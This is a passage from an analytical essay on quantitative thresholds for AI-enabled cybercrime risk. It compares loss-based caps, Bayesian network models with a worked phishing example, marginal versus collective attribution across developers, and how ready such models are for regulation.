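Most of the inputs are the researchers' own judgements, and their estimate of worldwide losses ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even at the bottom of that range, public access would add nearly $14 billion, so their main conclusion, that it exceeds the $1 billion limit, still holds. But it would hold with almost any inputs, because $1 billion is only 0.2% of $500 billion in worldwide losses. Any system that noticeably raised cybercrime would exceed the limit.

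The comparison also mixes two kinds of harm. California's figure refers to one disaster, while 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from less skilled attackers, mostly through large numbers of small crimes such as phishing. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the $1 billion only as a reference point. California's legislature has not chosen a cap of $1 billion a year on added losses worldwide, though such a cap might be a good policy.

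### The UC Berkeley proposal

Jackson and colleagues start from the wording of a threshold and break it into quantities that somebody could measure. Their review of companies' thresholds found the same few elements again and again, including the attacker's skill, previously unknown flaws, attacks on infrastructure and full automation. Apart from vague wording and the habit of comparing new systems with existing AI, they object to three things:

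- Companies concentrate on rare, dramatic attacks and may miss gradual changes in common ones.
- The thresholds are yes-or-no cut-offs, with no probabilities.
- It is often unclear whether a threshold describes the AI alone, the AI with a novice or the AI with an expert.

Their remedy is a Bayesian network, the kind of diagram SaferAI also uses. SaferAI's network mostly follows the steps of one attack, while the Berkeley network would connect everything relevant to a threshold, including defences. Each box needs a probability for every combination of values of the boxes that feed into it.

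A small example shows how this works. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in AI-written phishing emails, about the same as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary ones. Suppose that 20% of phishing emails are convincing enough to get the 54% rate, and that a company's filter stops 60% of those and 90% of the rest. The chance that an email leads to a click is:

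**(0.2 × 0.4 × 0.54) + (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.12) ≈ 5.3%**

| Situation | Convincing emails | Share of them the filter stops | Chance of a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20% | 60% | 5.3% |
| Attackers use AI | 80% | 60% | 17.5% |
| Attackers use AI, and a better filter stops 97% of all phishing | 80% | 97% | 1.4% |

If the limit were a 10% chance of a click, the AI system would be over it with the old filter and well under it with the new one. The change of filter would make no difference under a capability threshold. The drawback of a risk limit is that a company could release a system while defences were good and exceed the limit when they weakened. If the system were open-weight, the developer couldn't recall it.

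An investigator can also use the network to infer a cause from its result. If somebody has clicked, the chance that the email was convincing is 82% before AI and 99% after. Modellers can vary one box at a time to see which affects the limit most.

In the Berkeley case study, Jackson and colleagues gather evidence on AI-assisted phishing and defences against it, such as a test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97% of phishing emails with no false alarms. They then sketch a network whose final outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. They don't estimate the overall risk or make the calculations described above, and they conclude that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities.

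They also acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, that security companies may exaggerate the threats they sell protection against, and that somebody has to keep revising the network's structure and numbers. The number of probabilities needed for a yes-or-no box doubles with each yes-or-no input, so five inputs require 32 and ten require 1,024. Standard networks can't contain loops, so they can't show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

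The proposal overstates the contrast when it presents Bayesian networks as an alternative to Monte Carlo simulation, which it says typically needs historical data. SaferAI runs Monte Carlo simulations on a Bayesian network filled with expert estimates. The more important difference is in purpose. SaferAI's models produce a loss in dollars, while the Berkeley network would produce the probability that the world is in a state already labelled intolerable.

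### Several equally capable systems

Suppose three companies each have a system that would add $300 million a year to losses if it were the only one available. Attackers gain nothing from having more than one, so the three together also add $300 million. The amount attributed to each company is $300 million if its system is compared with having none of the three, and zero if the other two are assumed to be available already.

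| Comparison | Charged to each company | Sum of the charges |
|---|---|---|
| With a world without AI | $300 million | $900 million |
| With a world where the other two systems are available | $0 | $0 |
| Equal shares of the total | $100 million | $300 million |

If the cap is $200 million per company, all three exceed it under the first comparison but not under the other two, even though together they add $300 million in expected harm. Equal shares, which Shapley attribution would also give here, do add up to that total. But if three more companies released similar systems, each share would fall from $100 million to $50 million, and every company would look safer.

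The second comparison measures what companies call marginal risk. It is a reasonable measure for one company that can't influence the others, because withdrawing its own system would prevent no harm and would deprive its customers of the benefits. A regulator who can restrict all three systems should compare with a world without any of them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that different developers measure marginal risk against different baselines, including human performance.

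Anthropic describes safety as "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind says its framework will protect society only if all relevant organisations offer similar protection. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common minimum. Any system that can complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, would need stronger safeguards, whoever built it. Companies could still set stricter rules.

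The proposed rule is to act only when the lower end of a standard confidence interval for the success rate is above zero, so that the decision doesn't depend on one lucky run. That precaution doesn't work, because with the proposed method the lower end is above zero whenever at least one run succeeds. A system that succeeds 1% of the time would trigger the rule in about 10% of tests with ten runs and 63% of tests with a hundred. The rule also no longer distinguishes between the leading systems, since GPT-6.2 Astra has solved a harder range in every run it completed.

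Anterola and colleagues illustrate the need for a common rule with two systems from April 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High under its framework, which triggered safeguards, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply to Mythos Preview, the stronger model. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview anyway, but without a threshold, outsiders had no published commitment to hold the company to.

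### Benefits, and harms that dollars miss

The same system that adds losses may also prevent some. The Frontier Model Forum says companies have to weigh the benefits to defenders, and a cap on net losses would include those benefits automatically. Anterola and colleagues calculated that their estimated total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion if defenders' AI cancelled half of the added losses from less skilled attackers, and to about $18 billion if it cancelled all of them.

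A net figure can leave out who gains and who loses. If a system saved large banks $500 million and cost small clinics $400 million, the net loss would be negative even though the clinics were worse off. The same problem arises on a larger scale when benefits outside security are counted. A system that did $10 billion of useful work and added $400 million to losses would easily pass a cost-benefit test, but most of the victims would not have benefited from the work.

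Safety regulators often add a rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Touzet and colleagues explain that under this rule a company keeps adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A company already under its limit would still have to adopt a $20 million safeguard that prevented $100 million of losses. The rule suits AI well because it requires estimating only the effect of the next safeguard, not the total risk.

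Dollar totals also omit or distort some harms. The $500 billion estimate of worldwide losses, by Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti, leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. It includes spending on security, so if companies responded to AI by buying better defences, the measured harm could rise even as attacks became less successful. Equal losses can also differ greatly in importance, since a $500,000 loss might close a clinic but barely affect a bank.

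Deaths are the hardest harm to include in a dollar total. Governments put a dollar value on preventing a death, and a modeller could use that value. If it were $10 million, an attack that shut down hospitals and killed 20 people would count for $200 million, a fifth as much as a $1 billion theft. Many people would reject ranking the theft as worse. Separate limits for deaths and financial losses, as in California's definition, avoid the need to agree on a dollar value for a death.

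### The dispute over numbers

The main objection to using these models now is that a precise-looking figure gets more trust than it deserves. Touzet and colleagues favour quantification but warn about this bias. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues reported on similarly warned that a more elaborate model can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor.

Developers can also skew the estimates by choosing favorable inputs. Suppose a developer estimated the losses in scenario 5 with 5 gangs instead of 10, 150 attempts per gang instead of 200, and a recovery cost of $500,000 instead of $650,000. Together these changes would cut the estimated loss by about 70%, but no reviewer could call any of the three values unreasonable, because they all lie inside SaferAI's published ranges.

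Supporters of quantitative models reply that a judgement in words relies on the same assumptions but leaves them unstated. Two reviewers may agree that a system gives no "significant" help to attackers even though one would accept a 10% rise in losses and the other a threefold rise. A company that declares its safeguards sufficient has implicitly decided how likely an attack is, how much it would cost and how much harm is tolerable. With a written model, a critic can at least find the figure of 5 gangs and ask how the model accounts for the other 5.

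Independent review would make manipulation harder. Some workshop participants wanted developers to supply at least a basic risk model and outside evaluators to challenge it with their own information. The group also warned against letting one organisation help build a model and later audit it. Releasing every detail could help attackers, so Jackson and colleagues suggest publishing the main findings and sharing the sensitive parts only with trusted technical bodies.

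Both sides have a point, but they are partly discussing different uses of the estimates. There is a strong case for writing down assumptions even when the total is unreliable, but a much weaker one for basing decisions on the total. A sensible rule for now would let developers use a high estimate to justify extra safeguards, but not use a low one to avoid safeguards that a capability test had already triggered. They would then gain little by understating their estimates.

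### What each use requires

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model can be good enough for one purpose but not for another. The grades below apply that idea to the models as of December 2026.

| Use | What the model has to get right | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding disagreements | Which assumptions experts dispute | Yes |
| Choosing tests | Which uncertain inputs matter most | Mostly |
| Ranking defences | The order of their effects | Sometimes |
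| Release decisions | The total added loss, with a reliable upper end | Only alongside other evidence |
| Legal limits | A total that independent auditors can reproduce | No |

Risk models can usefully show where experts disagree even if the estimated losses are wrong. In SaferAI's survey, for example, experts differed over whether a lack of skill or a lack of criminal connections keeps people out of ransomware. The results can also help researchers choose what to study next. All four risk factors contribute about equally to SaferAI's uncertainty, but tests of AI systems mainly inform one of them, the chance that an attack succeeds. Another hacking benchmark may therefore be less useful than research into how many criminals would start attacking, or attack more often.

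A model can rank defences correctly even if its dollar total is wrong. But SaferAI's human and simulated experts disagreed about which step of an attack AI would help with most. So a defender could use the model to set aside steps that hardly matter under either set of answers, but not to pick the most important step.

Release decisions need a reliable upper bound on harm, and it is unclear whether current risk models provide one. Workshop participants thought many of the models give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the possible attacks. Anterola and colleagues call their figure an upper bound, because it ignores defenders' use of AI. SaferAI's models cover only some attacks and ignore defenders' use of AI, so their totals aren't reliable bounds in either direction. They also lack a measured value for the share of attackers who get past safeguards, which a company would need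 for its own system.

A legal limit on risk has to be enforceable even when a company with billions of dollars at stake disputes it. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, replacing simulated experts with human ones raised some totals more than tenfold, so two honest auditors could easily disagree about whether a limit had been exceeded. California's law penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, not for exceeding a common level of risk. The European Union's code of practice calls for risk modelling with state-of-the-art methods but doesn't define them. Lawmakers could already require companies to publish their loss estimates, the assumptions behind them and the level of harm they consider acceptable. Each company would then have to say what it means by "severe", and regulators could later use the published information to set a limit.
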